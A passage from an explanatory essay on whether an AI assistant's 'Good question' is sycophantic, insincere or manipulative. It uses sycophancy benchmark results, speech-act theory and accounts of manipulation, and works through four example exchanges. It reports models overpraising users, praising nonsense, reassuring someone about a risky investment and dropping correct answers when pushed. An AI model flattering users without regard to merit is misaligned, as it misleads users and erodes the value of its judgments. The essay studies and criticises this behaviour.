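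Two members of Vennemeyer's team read 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and labelled the praise in each as warranted or excessive. The team fitted SYPR's constants to some of these labels and tested the measure on the rest. Given one reply that the annotators had called excessive and one that they had not, SYPR scored the excessive one higher about 92 per cent of the time. The figure was 70 per cent when GPT-5.4 judged the replies and 85 per cent when only praise was counted, so knowing who the user is does seem to matter.

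### What the models praised

The full test has 13,200 items, each pairing an invented user with a message. Some users state who they are, and others reveal it over a few turns of conversation. School mathematics, economics and chemistry have right answers. The other subjects are moral reasoning and two kinds of impressive-sounding nonsense, philosophical and corporate. The nonsense items are close to Plutarch's trap, and the models often fell into it. When a supposed teacher offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality".

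The overall rates are about 15 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 12 per cent for Claude, but they vary widely by subject. On moral reasoning, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 41.9 per cent for Claude. On economics and chemistry, Claude's rates were 1.3 and 0.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4's were 0.0 and 1.0 per cent in the replies that people labelled by hand. Unlike most requests for advice, these questions have answer keys, which seems to reduce praise, perhaps because a model that can tell an answer is wrong has little reason to praise it.

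The overall figures are too unreliable to rank Claude and GPT-5.4. Half of the items ended with "What do you think?" and half did not, so a model's overall rate should fall midway between its rates for the two halves. It does for Claude and for the other two models tested, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose overall rates were 29.0 and 32.3 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the paper gives 7.1 per cent without the question and 15.2 per cent with it, so the overall rate should be about 11 per cent, but the paper gives 15.1. One of these numbers is probably a mistake. If the mistake is in the overall rate, GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude. The human annotators put the two nearly level, at 17.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 18.6 per cent for Claude.

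All four models gave excessive praise more often when the user asked what they thought, which is where good manners excuse it least.

The most telling result is that praise varied far less than was warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the items into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest. These values are on a fitted scale that runs much higher than the invented one above. Observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87, so the lowest group got about ten times the praise it warranted and the highest got less than a quarter.

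The figure of 8.12 is somewhat uncertain because the measure ignores shortfalls. When the observed praise is 1.87, a warrant of 4 and a warrant of 8 both give zero excess, so the labels do little to determine how high the warrant should go. Even if the true ceiling were much lower, though, the model's praise would still be only weakly related to merit. The employee's compliment has the same fault, and identifying it here requires no assumption about motives.

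All four models most often praised users for insight, telling them that a remark was original, nuanced or deep, and most of the excess praise was of this kind. Praise for getting something done was usually deserved. "Good question" seems closer to praise for insight, but the study offers no direct evidence about it, because the test messages were answers and statements, not questions, and openers such as "Good question" were not scored separately. To apply the measure to exchange A, someone would have to judge how good a question "What is the capital of Australia?" is, and no benchmark provides a correct rating for that.

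How much praise is too much is also partly a matter of taste. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is universally correct, and that a tutor for children may reasonably praise more than an adviser to professionals. To see whether outsiders shared their judgment, they gave a definition of praise, but no other training, to two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers scored 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers, who had scored 0.74 between themselves. So people's judgments of excessive praise overlap, but they draw the line in somewhat different places.

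The formula also treats experts oddly. V and E both have a maximum of 1, so an expert whom everybody expects to score 1 can never exceed expectations. However good her work is, it warrants no more praise than work that merely meets them. That makes sense for an engineer doing sums, but it would be a strange way to respond to a mathematician who has just proved something remarkable.

### What experts call sycophantic

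Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing a correct answer to a wrong one when the user pushes back received the highest average rating, 2.13. Unwarranted praise of the user came fourth, at 1.74.

This result is weaker evidence against "Great question!" than it looks, because the item includes the word "unwarranted", and few people would defend praise described that way. The experts also rated expressing excitement in engaging with the user, which averaged −0.16, and a generally positive tone not directed at the user, which came last at −0.64. They weren't asked which category "Great question!" belongs to, so a critic can count it as unwarranted praise and a defender can count it as excitement or tone.

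The experts also disagreed a good deal with one another. Averaged over all 106 of them, the ratings were very stable, with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1. For a single expert the figure was 0.18, so one expert's view of a given behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Yet 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (September 2026) reports a similar split in the wider literature, with broad agreement that assistants should not give way to users on substance, while social sycophancy may be acceptable or not depending on the context.

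About two-thirds of the experts worked in the United States, where "good question" is especially common, and 84 per cent were academics. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in industry and outside the English-speaking world were under-represented. A panel from elsewhere might distinguish tone from praise differently.

Ye and colleagues follow the usual practice in AI research of treating sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, without assuming anything about intentions. Sycophantic praise in this sense differs from flattery, because it is possible to overpraise someone without flattering them and to flatter someone using only deserved praise.

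### Sorting the four exchanges

The answer "Great question! Canberra" is slightly sycophantic, since the question deserved no praise. The praise isn't flattery if the user hears it as a ritual. But if the user takes it as a judgment of the question, it has the main fault of flattery, provided the assistant would have said the same about almost any question.

The praise in exchange B is deserved, but it is reliable only if the assistant doesn't give the same praise to questions that expose no gap in the proof. A reader can't tell that from one reply. "The book skips a step here" is useful either way, because the user can check the book.

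Exchange C is the most troubling of the three that involve no sale. A user is worried about putting all their savings into one share, and the assistant tells them how seriously they take their future. Plutarch warns against flatterers who call recklessness courage and extravagance generosity, and he thinks praise of a person's character does more lasting damage than praise of a single act. The compliment in C comes close to both, since it describes a risky plan as a sign of prudence. Aristotle's friendly person would accept causing a little disappointment here. The assistant could still have encouraged the user by praising the one sensible thing they did, which was to ask before buying. "It's good that you're checking first" does this and leaves the assistant free to explain why the plan is dangerous.

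In exchange D, the shop is like Aristotle's flatterer, because it uses pleasantness to sell its paid plan. If the customer's question was excellent, SYPR would not detect this, since a deserved compliment has an excess of zero no matter who profits from it.

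## Whether the compliment can be genuine

Praise can be deserved and still seem fake. A blogger at SwiftRocks complains in *A system prompt to get AI to stop pretending to be human* that phrases such as "great question!" are unnecessary and feel "obviously fake and dystopian". OpenAI described similar phrases as "genuine touches". The two may disagree less than it seems, because people call praise genuine for different reasons.

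When people call a compliment genuine, they sometimes mean that the speaker feels it, as when a lecturer says "good question" because the question impressed her. Sometimes they mean that she says it about good questions and not poor ones. They may also mean that the praise has no hidden purpose, such as getting better evaluations from the class.

Praise can be genuine in one of these senses and not in another. An uncle who admires every question his niece asks means what he says and hides nothing, but she can't learn from him which of her questions are good. An examiner who reads "good question" off a marking scheme may be bored but still accurate. A salesman can be impressed by a sharp question but say so only to help the sale.

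OpenAI has been fairly open about the purpose of its compliments. It announced them in a post, which BGR quotes, explaining that GPT-5 had "felt too formal before". Most users probably never saw the post, and it doesn't mention that a friendlier product keeps more customers, but few people would be surprised to hear that.

The compliments could also reflect the quality of the questions, and outsiders could test this. OpenAI published no such test, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise in later models rose only weakly with merit. Nothing in the announcement suggests that GPT-5 feels admiration for users' questions, and OpenAI may not have meant to claim that it does.

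### What the speaker would have to mean

Whether an assistant could mean "Good question" depends on what state of mind the phrase calls for. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I apologise" in the right circumstances is making an apology rather than reporting one. Philosophers call these speech acts.

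The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the act never happens. A passer-by who declares that a ship is now called the *Noam Chomsky* has not named it, because he has no authority to do so. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of a standard. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch without intending to go has still made a promise, but an insincere one. A speech act's sincerity condition is the state of mind the speaker must have for the act to be sincere. For a promise it is the intention to do what was promised, for an assertion it is belief, and for an apology it is regret.

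In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin says that a person who says "I congratulate you" while feeling annoyed has still performed the act of congratulating, though he should not have. Austin puts compliments in the same family as congratulations, thanks and condolences, and remarks that this family leaves "special scope for insincerity". So a lecturer who says "good question" while annoyed has still given a compliment, even if an insincere one.

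It is less clear what was missing from her mind. Austin wonders whether congratulating someone requires feeling pleasure or only thinking that the person has done well. The answer matters for an assistant, since it may be easier to argue that a program has something like a thought than that it has something like pleasure.

Whether the compliment can be genuine also depends on what kind of speech act "Good question" is. Searle sorted speech acts partly by how their words are meant to fit the world. The usual example is a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the trolley doesn't match their lists, the husband should change what's in it, but the detective should change his list. Orders are like the husband's list and assertions are like the detective's. Thanks and congratulations, which Searle calls expressives, are like neither because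 they take the facts for granted and express an attitude to them.

If "Good question" is an expressive, the speaker is expressing pleasure at the question and is sincere if they feel it. If it is an assertion, the speaker is claiming that the question is good and is sincere if they believe it. Searle's simplest test for an assertion, which he admits is imperfect, is whether one can call it true or false. "Thank you" fails because nobody replies "That's false", but a colleague can reply to "That's a good question" with "It isn't, we settled it last week", so it passes.

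The phrase can also be a mere courtesy that acknowledges the question. Some philosophers define congratulation broadly enough to include this. On their definition, the speaker either expresses gladness or just does what the occasion calls for, and both sides know which. It would be rather rude to ask someone who is only being courteous whether they mean it.

People can use the same two words for all of these purposes. Austin ends his lectures by discussing the word "good". Philosophers had said people use it to express approval, to commend or to grade, and he thought nobody would understand it properly without a full list of such acts. A rough way to tell these uses apart is to ask what the hearer could sensibly reply. Exchange A is mostly courtesy, because answering "Great question! Canberra" with "Was it really?" would be a joke. Exchange B contains a judgment, because the user could seriously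 answer "Good question, the book skips a step here" with "Is it? I thought I had misread the proof."

### Whether a language model can mean it

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can perform speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes that the more general discussions tend to argue that they can't, and cites papers by Reto Gubelmann and by Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale. A few philosophers allow that models might perform some, mainly assertions.

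One of the fullest negative arguments is about apologies. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. They add that an apology requires an attitude about oneself, which a program cannot acquire by copying sentences that contain "I". A person who hears somebody say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, but doesn't become angry too. They think a chatbot's apology is at most like a bank's recording that says "We apologize for the delay" to callers on hold, which the bank could replace with music at little loss.

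Only part of this argument applies to compliments. Magnus and colleagues also say that apologising requires taking responsibility and being able to do better in future, but saying "good question" requires neither. Still, if chatbots have no beliefs, they cannot believe that a question is good, so the compliment fails its sincerity condition even when it is only a judgment.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, are more open to the idea that chatbots can assert things. They observe that informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose, and that chatbots seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Chatbots also do much of what we expect from people who assert something, such as explaining their reasons and retracting claims shown to be unsupported.

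Williams and Bayne raise four objections to this that they consider weighty: chatbots may not understand their words, may be unable to form beliefs or intentions, may be unable to keep track of what the hearer believes, and may not be answerable to the rules that govern assertion. They conclude that chatbots are "proto-assertors", borderline cases that the ordinary concept of assertion doesn't settle. If they are right, an assistant might meet the sincerity condition for "Good question" to some degree when the phrase is a judgment, but that wouldn't show that the assistant feels admiration.

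Another view is that someone else speaks through the machine. Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her out for a bag of flour. She says the words, but her father is the one making the request. Williams and Bayne doubt that this comparison fits chatbots, partly because a typical conversation has no obvious person in the father's position. It fits the August compliments better than most chatbot output, since OpenAI decided to add them. But those compliments can express only the company's courtesy, not its judgment of the question, like the recorded voice that thanks callers for holding.

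Fintan Mallory treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. People can use Orion's belt to find a star without believing in a hunter in the sky, and they can likewise learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as assertion. Magnus and colleagues accept this for assertions, at least for the sake of argument, but not for apologies, because a user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns only about the pretend chatbot. They make an exception for a chatbot that apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Users could learn something from those apologies without believing that anyone was sorry.

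The same exception applies to compliments, so much of the practical dispute doesn't require a theory of machine minds. How much a user can learn from "Good question" depends on whether the assistant reserves the phrase for good questions, not on whether it feels admiration or has any other inner experience.

Designers still have to decide what to do while philosophers disagree. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends being wary of expressives from language models, because judging whether such an utterance is valid seems to require a mind behind it, but it allows exceptions depending on context. This caution is sensible for "I'm so impressed by your question" but weaker as an objection to "Good question", which doesn't refer to the model.

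Critics who are certain that an assistant has no mind should be careful with the word "insincere". Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to spell out a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. The ants assert nothing, so they can't be lying. If assistants are like the ants, "Good question" is an imitation of a compliment, though the user may still enjoy it. In Austin's terms, it is a misfire, in which no compliment is made, rather than an abuse, in which a compliment is made insincerely.

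### Whether it is bullshit

A blunter charge is that the phrase is bullshit. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) uses the word for speech that someone produces without caring whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter ignores it. Bullshit can therefore turn out to be true, as Philosophy Now points out, and the fault lies in how the speaker came to say it.

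Frankfurt's best-known example is almost as trivial as a stock compliment. After an operation, Fania Pascal told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. *On Bullshit* interprets her fault as not even trying to get it right. Most people would take Pascal's side, and defenders of "Good question" could fairly say that its critics are as fussy as Wittgenstein.

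Many writers have applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards "politeness to persons, indifference to truth-conditions", so a model confidently gives the time of a meeting without access to anyone's calendar. But Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbot apologies are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. An apology can be sincere or insincere, but it can't be true or false, so it makes no sense to accuse someone of not caring whether it is true. They think the charge would need a broader definition of bullshit, such as indifference to whether the apology succeeds as an apology.

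The charge of bullshit applies more readily to "Good question" than to "Sorry", because "Good question" can be false. If the assistant offers it as a judgment but would have said it about any question, it fits Frankfurt's definition except for the speaker's state of mind. If it is only a courtesy, then like "Dear Sir" it doesn't aim at truth, and the charge fails. But defenders who call it a courtesy can't also claim that it is genuine in the sense of tracking the question's quality.

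The charge of indifference to the truth has a gap when it is made against the assistant, because indifference is an attitude and an assistant may have no attitudes. The charge fits the training better, since thumbs-up ratings can reward a compliment whether or not the question was good. It is less convincing against the company. OpenAI tested for sycophancy before it announced the compliments, which it probably wouldn't have done if it didn't care at all about the truth.

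The blogger's complaint that assistants "mimic human social patterns" seems closer to a charge of what the philosopher Max Black called humbug. Prospect quotes his definition, which is roughly a deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes that stops short of lying. Even when a question is excellent, "Good question" can be humbug if it suggests admiration that isn't there. But humbug has to deceive, and the phrase doesn't deceive a user who finds it obviously fake.

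### What a user can learn from it

Whether praise tracks quality is a matter of degree, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Suppose that 30 per cent of a user's questions are strong, and that the assistant praises 90 per cent of the strong ones and 85 per cent of the weak ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it praises 270 of the 300 strong ones and 595 of the 700 weak ones. A user who hears "Good question" should then work out the chance that the question was strong as follows:

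270 / (270 + 595) = 0.31

Before the compliment the chance was 30 per cent, and after it the chance is about 31 per cent. Now suppose that the assistant still praises 90 per cent of the strong questions but only 10 per cent of the weak ones:

270 / (270 + 70) = 0.79

The same words now raise the chance from 30 per cent to about 79 per cent. In general, if p is the share of questions that are strong, s the share of strong questions that receive praise and w the share of weak questions that receive it, the chance that a praised question is strong is:

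ps / (ps + (1 − p)w)

For a given user, this depends only on the ratio of s to w. An assistant that praised 45 per cent of strong questions and 5 per cent of weak ones would give half as many compliments as the choosy assistant above, but each would still raise the chance to 79 per cent. An assistant makes its praise informative mainly by withholding it from weak questions. If the undiscriminating assistant started praising every strong question and changed nothing else, the chance would rise only from 31 to about 34 per cent.

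The compliment's effect also depends on what the user already believes about the question. In exchange A, the user asks for the capital of Australia and knows that this isn't a penetrating question. If they give it a 1 per cent chance of being strong, the choosy assistant's compliment raises that to about 8 per cent, and the undiscriminating assistant's leaves it at about 1. In exchange B, the user doesn't know whether they have found a gap in the proof or misunderstood it. If they think the chances are even, praise from the choosy assistant raises their estimate to 90 per cent, while praise from the undiscriminating one raises it to 51. Overuse therefore removes most of the information the compliment could have given the user in B, but makes almost no difference to the user in A.

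### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry information when the sender and receiver want similar things, and that it generally carries less as their interests diverge. You can learn from a friend who recommends a dish, because he wants you to enjoy your dinner. You learn little from a waiter who recommends every dish on the menu, because although he may want that too, he also wants to sell you the dish.

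A company that wants to keep its users has a strong reason to make its assistant's answers right, because people notice when their code doesn't run or a train it recommended doesn't exist. It has less reason to make the assistant's compliments accurate. People rarely find out that their question wasn't good, so the company loses little if the assistant praises too much, and it gains a little each time somebody is pleased.

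Williams and Bayne report a related point from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that a speaker can assert something only if losing credibility would be bad for that speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism but has no interests that criticism could harm. An assistant that its makers retrain after complaints about flattery looks much the same, so the company's credibility, rather than the assistant's, has to keep the praise honest.

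Praise gradually loses its value when an assistant overuses it. Extra praise for weak questions pleases people most while they still think the assistant is selective, just as a ruler who puts less silver in each coin profits for as long as people accept the new coins at the old value. In the figures below, the assistant praises 90 per cent of strong questions and a rising share of weak ones.

| Weak questions that receive praise | Chance that a praised question is strong |
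|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 31 per cent |

Users who formed their view of the assistant at the top of the table will be badly misled at the bottom, because they will still take the phrase to mean a 79 per cent chance that the question is good, when the chance is only 31 per cent. Once they notice, they will ignore the phrase, and the assistant will have no easy way to tell someone that a question is good. It can try "great" or "brilliant", but the same pressure applies to those words.

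Magnus and colleagues describe the same loss in people who apologise whenever anyone seems upset, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Such apologies may still show respect or deference, but they lack "any real weight".

Human habit seems a rather low standard for an assistant, because its makers can measure how often it praises weak questions and change that, which nobody can do for lecturers. Defenders reasonably reply that people also say "good question" without meaning it. Interviewees say it to gain time and lecturers say it out of habit, so an assistant that does the same is no worse than they are. That may be true, but nobody seems to have measured how often people say it about weak questions. Listeners can also use a speaker's tone, or the knowledge that a particular lecturer hardly ever says it, and those cues are mostly missing from text on a screen.

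The other reply repeats the politeness defence that a courtesy, such as "good morning", doesn't have to inform anyone. That is enough to excuse exchange A. But unlike "good morning", which has no other important use, "good question" is also the ordinary way to tell someone that their question was good. An assistant that uses it as a greeting makes it less useful for that purpose.

The explanation in exchange B carries information because the user can check it. Users would soon catch an assistant that added "The book skips a step here" to every answer about a proof, but it could add "Good question" to all of them for years without being caught.

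## Whether the phrase is manipulation

A compliment that nobody can check may still affect the person who hears it. People who call "Good question" manipulative usually mean that it makes users like or trust the assistant without giving them a reason to.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. Much influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya to change her plans, and lists ten things he might try instead. The first is to charm her into wanting to please him, and others include nagging her and making her feel guilty.

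Defining manipulation is separate from deciding when it is wrong. Few philosophers think it is always wrong, since tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified. Showing that "Good question" is manipulative would therefore not settle whether an assistant should say it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. "Good question" puts no pressure on anyone, so calling it manipulative requires a different definition.

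*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weaknesses may be mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses, or one person's particular fears and hopes. On this view, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, while a nutrition label isn't manipulative because it works by informing people.

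Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who operates a machine by its levers. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. For Noggle, manipulation is an attempt to move someone further from one of these ideals, and it needn't involve a falsehood. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack can bully Jill more easily when she is anxious, so he reminds her that she may lose her job. What he says is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

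Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Even if she sees exactly what he is doing, it still seems manipulative. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it happened depends on how perceptive the target is. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what colleagues will think of the car, and the buyer sees through this appeal to pride. On the hidden-influence view, the salesman hasn't manipulated the buyer. Susser and colleagues can reasonably reply that he tried and failed, but they can't say the same of the father, because his daughter gives in.

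Klenk's own definition is that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this disregard indifference. Even good arguments can be manipulative, because the indifference is in how the manipulator chose the method. For example, a politician is manipulative if she gives voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. The employee who would have praised his manager's report whatever its quality is indifferent in much the same way.

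### The accounts applied to the four exchanges

The verdicts in this table assume that somebody means the compliment to have an effect on the user.

| Exchange | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Great question! Canberra" | No | Hardly | Yes, if the phrase is there only to please |
| B: "Good question, the book skips a step here" | No | No | Only if any question would have received the phrase |
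| C: praise for a worried investor | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the praise is there only to soothe |
| D: "Great question!", then the shop's own plan | Doubtful | Yes, if the praise is there to help the sale | Yes, on the same condition |

In exchange A, the phrase is in plain view, and users can easily guess that a company wants people to like its product. It also doesn't bear on any decision, except perhaps whether to use the assistant again. On Noggle's account, the phrase is manipulative only if someone is trying to make the user believe that the question was great, or feel proud of it, which seems unlikely. But exchange A easily meets Klenk's two conditions if the company wants users to feel warmly towards the assistant and has picked a phrase that has that effect whether or not they have anything to feel good about.

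Flowers in a hotel lobby meet the same conditions, which is a problem for this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about dressing up for a job interview. One good suit is weak evidence of what someone is like on other days, but it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation. Klenk accepts that the category is broad, holds that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance between parents and small children. Showing that exchange A fits Klenk's definition therefore does little to show that it was wrong.

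The compliment in B comes with a reason, so the user gains a true belief and some justified pride. B is the most clearly non-manipulative of the four cases on Noggle's account. It is less clear on Klenk's, because an assistant might choose "the book skips a step here" to inform the user but open with "Good question" out of a habit of pleasing everyone.

Exchange C comes closest to manipulation on all three accounts. Worry is a fitting response to the idea of putting all one's savings into one share, because it keeps attention on the risk. Praising the user for taking the future seriously moves attention from the share to the user's character and relieves a useful fear. The influence may also be hidden, since people don't always realize that a compliment has reassured them. Susser and colleagues worry about technology that detects such weaknesses, and cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook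 could tell when teenagers felt insecure. The assistant in C doesn't need surveillance to detect the user's worry, because it is plain from the conversation.

The accounts disagree about D because customers know that shops are trying to sell them things. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them, but the shop's objective becomes obvious in the sentence after the compliment. The customer may still miss the connection between the compliment and the offer. On Noggle's account, it doesn't matter whether the customer sees that connection or whether the question was excellent. The quality of a question has no bearing on whether a plan is worth its price, just as Jill's job has no bearing on the holidays. If the shop added the compliment to help the sale, it was trying to give the customer's good mood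 more weight than it deserved.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics seldom spell out the whole argument for calling the phrase manipulative. It could go like this:

1. The phrase pleases users.
2. Because it pleases them, they trust the assistant more or use it more.
3. The phrase gives them no reason to do so.
4. Somebody else benefits.
5. Users don't notice that this is happening.

Therefore the phrase manipulates them.

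The first premise is true of some users and plainly false of others, such as those who complained in August 2025 about being praised by a machine. A critic only needs it to be true on average, or of the users most likely to be swayed.

The second premise combines two effects. Praise might make people more likely to return to the assistant, and it might make them more likely to believe its answers. The first is not sinister, since people may return to a café because the staff are friendly without thinking any better of the coffee. The second would be more worrying, because trust should match how reliable the assistant is. Experiments are needed to find out whether praise has this effect.

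The third premise is more convincing about trusting the assistant than about using it. "Great question!" is no evidence that the answer is correct, but somebody who enjoys a friendly manner has a good reason to use a friendly assistant. The premise also fails for an assistant that praises only good questions. Telling good questions from bad ones takes some competence, so its praise would be modest evidence that it knows the subject.

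Nobody disputes the fourth premise, since companies gain when people like their products. But they also gain from correct answers, and manipulation doesn't require a selfish motive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner, which benefits only her. If someone else gains from a compliment, that is a reason to look at it more closely, but it doesn't show that the compliment is manipulative.

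The fifth premise depends on what users have to notice. They can all see the phrase, but few will ask whether it has made them a little more inclined to believe the answer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. By that measure, a compliment is more covert than a discount and less covert than the ranking of posts on social media. Carroll and colleagues also think that people who are aware of an influence are either persuaded by it, if they assent, or coerced, if they don't. Neither category fits a user who notices "Great question!", dislikes it and reads on.

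Noticing flattery may protect people less than they expect. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people rated a computer more highly after it flattered them, even though they recognised the flattery was insincere. A critic might therefore drop the fifth premise, but would then also have to give up the hidden-influence account.

Defenders can also reply that every opening influences the reader, so it may seem unfair to object to a warm one. Even a one-word answer such as "Canberra" affects people, and users of the first GPT-5 found its manner cold. Advocates of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, make the same argument about cafeterias, where something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded underground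 train but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Likewise, a company can't avoid influencing its users, but it is still responsible for which influence it chooses and why. Choosing a tone to make answers easier to read is different from choosing it to make people less critical of them.

### Whether a program can have the intention

Susser and colleagues require an intention, and Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt. It is not obvious that an assistant attempts anything.

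Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a language model cannot be a sycophant. In ancient Athens the word meant an informer or malicious accuser, and it came to mean a flatterer only much later. In all its senses, they say, a sycophant is a person who acts for a purpose. In their view, language models have no interests and no notion of advantage, so they cannot flatter anyone for gain. Germani and Spitale prefer the word "complacent", meaning that models tend not to question what users tell them. They worry that calling models sycophantic misdirects blame, because it encourages people to correct the models' manners and ignore the rewards that produced them.

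That worry is reasonable, but "complacent" describes agreement better than praise. The user in exchange A made no claim for the assistant to question. The assistant added "Great question!", and a complacent assistant could just as well have answered only "Canberra". Some philosophers in the debate over chatbots and assertion treat chatbots as borderline cases, so Germani and Spitale are also more certain about machine minds than that debate justifies.

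Du and colleagues agree that AI systems lack intentions and self-interest, but keep the word "sycophancy" because people may respond to an assistant's flattery in much the same way as to human flattery. They say human flatterers usually work within a known hierarchy, whereas an assistant has no fixed rank, and they describe its flattery as excessive protection of the user's face. They also say that skilled human flatterers offer unsolicited praise, while assistants mostly wait for an opinion or a feeling to affirm. "Good question" is an exception, because a user who asks for the capital of Australia has expressed neither.

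Carroll and colleagues assess AI manipulation on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Under one definition of harm they discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four criteria into a definition, and they find difficulties with each. If intent is left out, for example, a system that stumbles on a manipulative tactic once while trying things at random counts as a manipulator.

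Under a test that Henry Ashton adapted from criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An assistant that says "Good question" could certainly have left it out. But it seldom learns whether the user was pleased, and although it could probably explain the effect of compliments if asked, that doesn't show that it considered the effect before replying. It is also unclear what the assistant would gain. The company behind the assistant fits this test much better, since it can measure whether users are pleased, predict that they will be, and profit when they are.

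Another test treats a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when that behaviour had different effects on the world. If users came to hate compliments, a finished model would keep giving them until somebody told it to stop, but another round of training on users' ratings would probably remove them. The model and the process that trains it therefore respond to the effect on users only when taken together.

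Critics can use this to answer Germani and Spitale. A flower's colour is there because it attracts bees, even though the flower doesn't intend to attract them. If a compliment is there because users rewarded it, it has a similar kind of purpose, whether or not anybody had it in mind. Klenk makes this argument about pages that make subscriptions hard to cancel. Their function is to keep customers locked in, even if no single employee intended that.

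Something can have a manipulative function without anyone being to blame. Blame requires people who could have acted differently. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others through recklessness, by wanting a result and not caring enough about how they get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers extending this idea to designers who take too little care to stop their systems from manipulating people. After April 2025, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that ratings can produce flattery. But it tested for sycophancy before adding the August compliments, so "reckless" seems too strong.

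People at OpenAI chose to add the August compliments, so explaining them doesn't require a theory of function. OpenAI said it wanted to make ChatGPT more personable. That means influencing how users feel, but nothing in the announcement suggests a plan to exploit anyone's weaknesses. Germani and Spitale distinguish developers who make a model too agreeable by accident from developers who exploit its agreeableness to keep people using it. OpenAI's decision fits neither description well, because it was deliberate but may have been only an attempt to make ChatGPT polite.

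Exchange D is harder to judge than it looks, for the same reason. The shop may have instructed its assistant to compliment customers before making an offer, in which case the intention is an ordinary human one. Or the shop may have asked only for recommendations of its own plan, and the model already tended to say "Great question!" The customer would see the same words either way. In the second case, the shop profits from a compliment it never requested, and its fault, if any, is not having removed it.

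### Whether training rewards flattery

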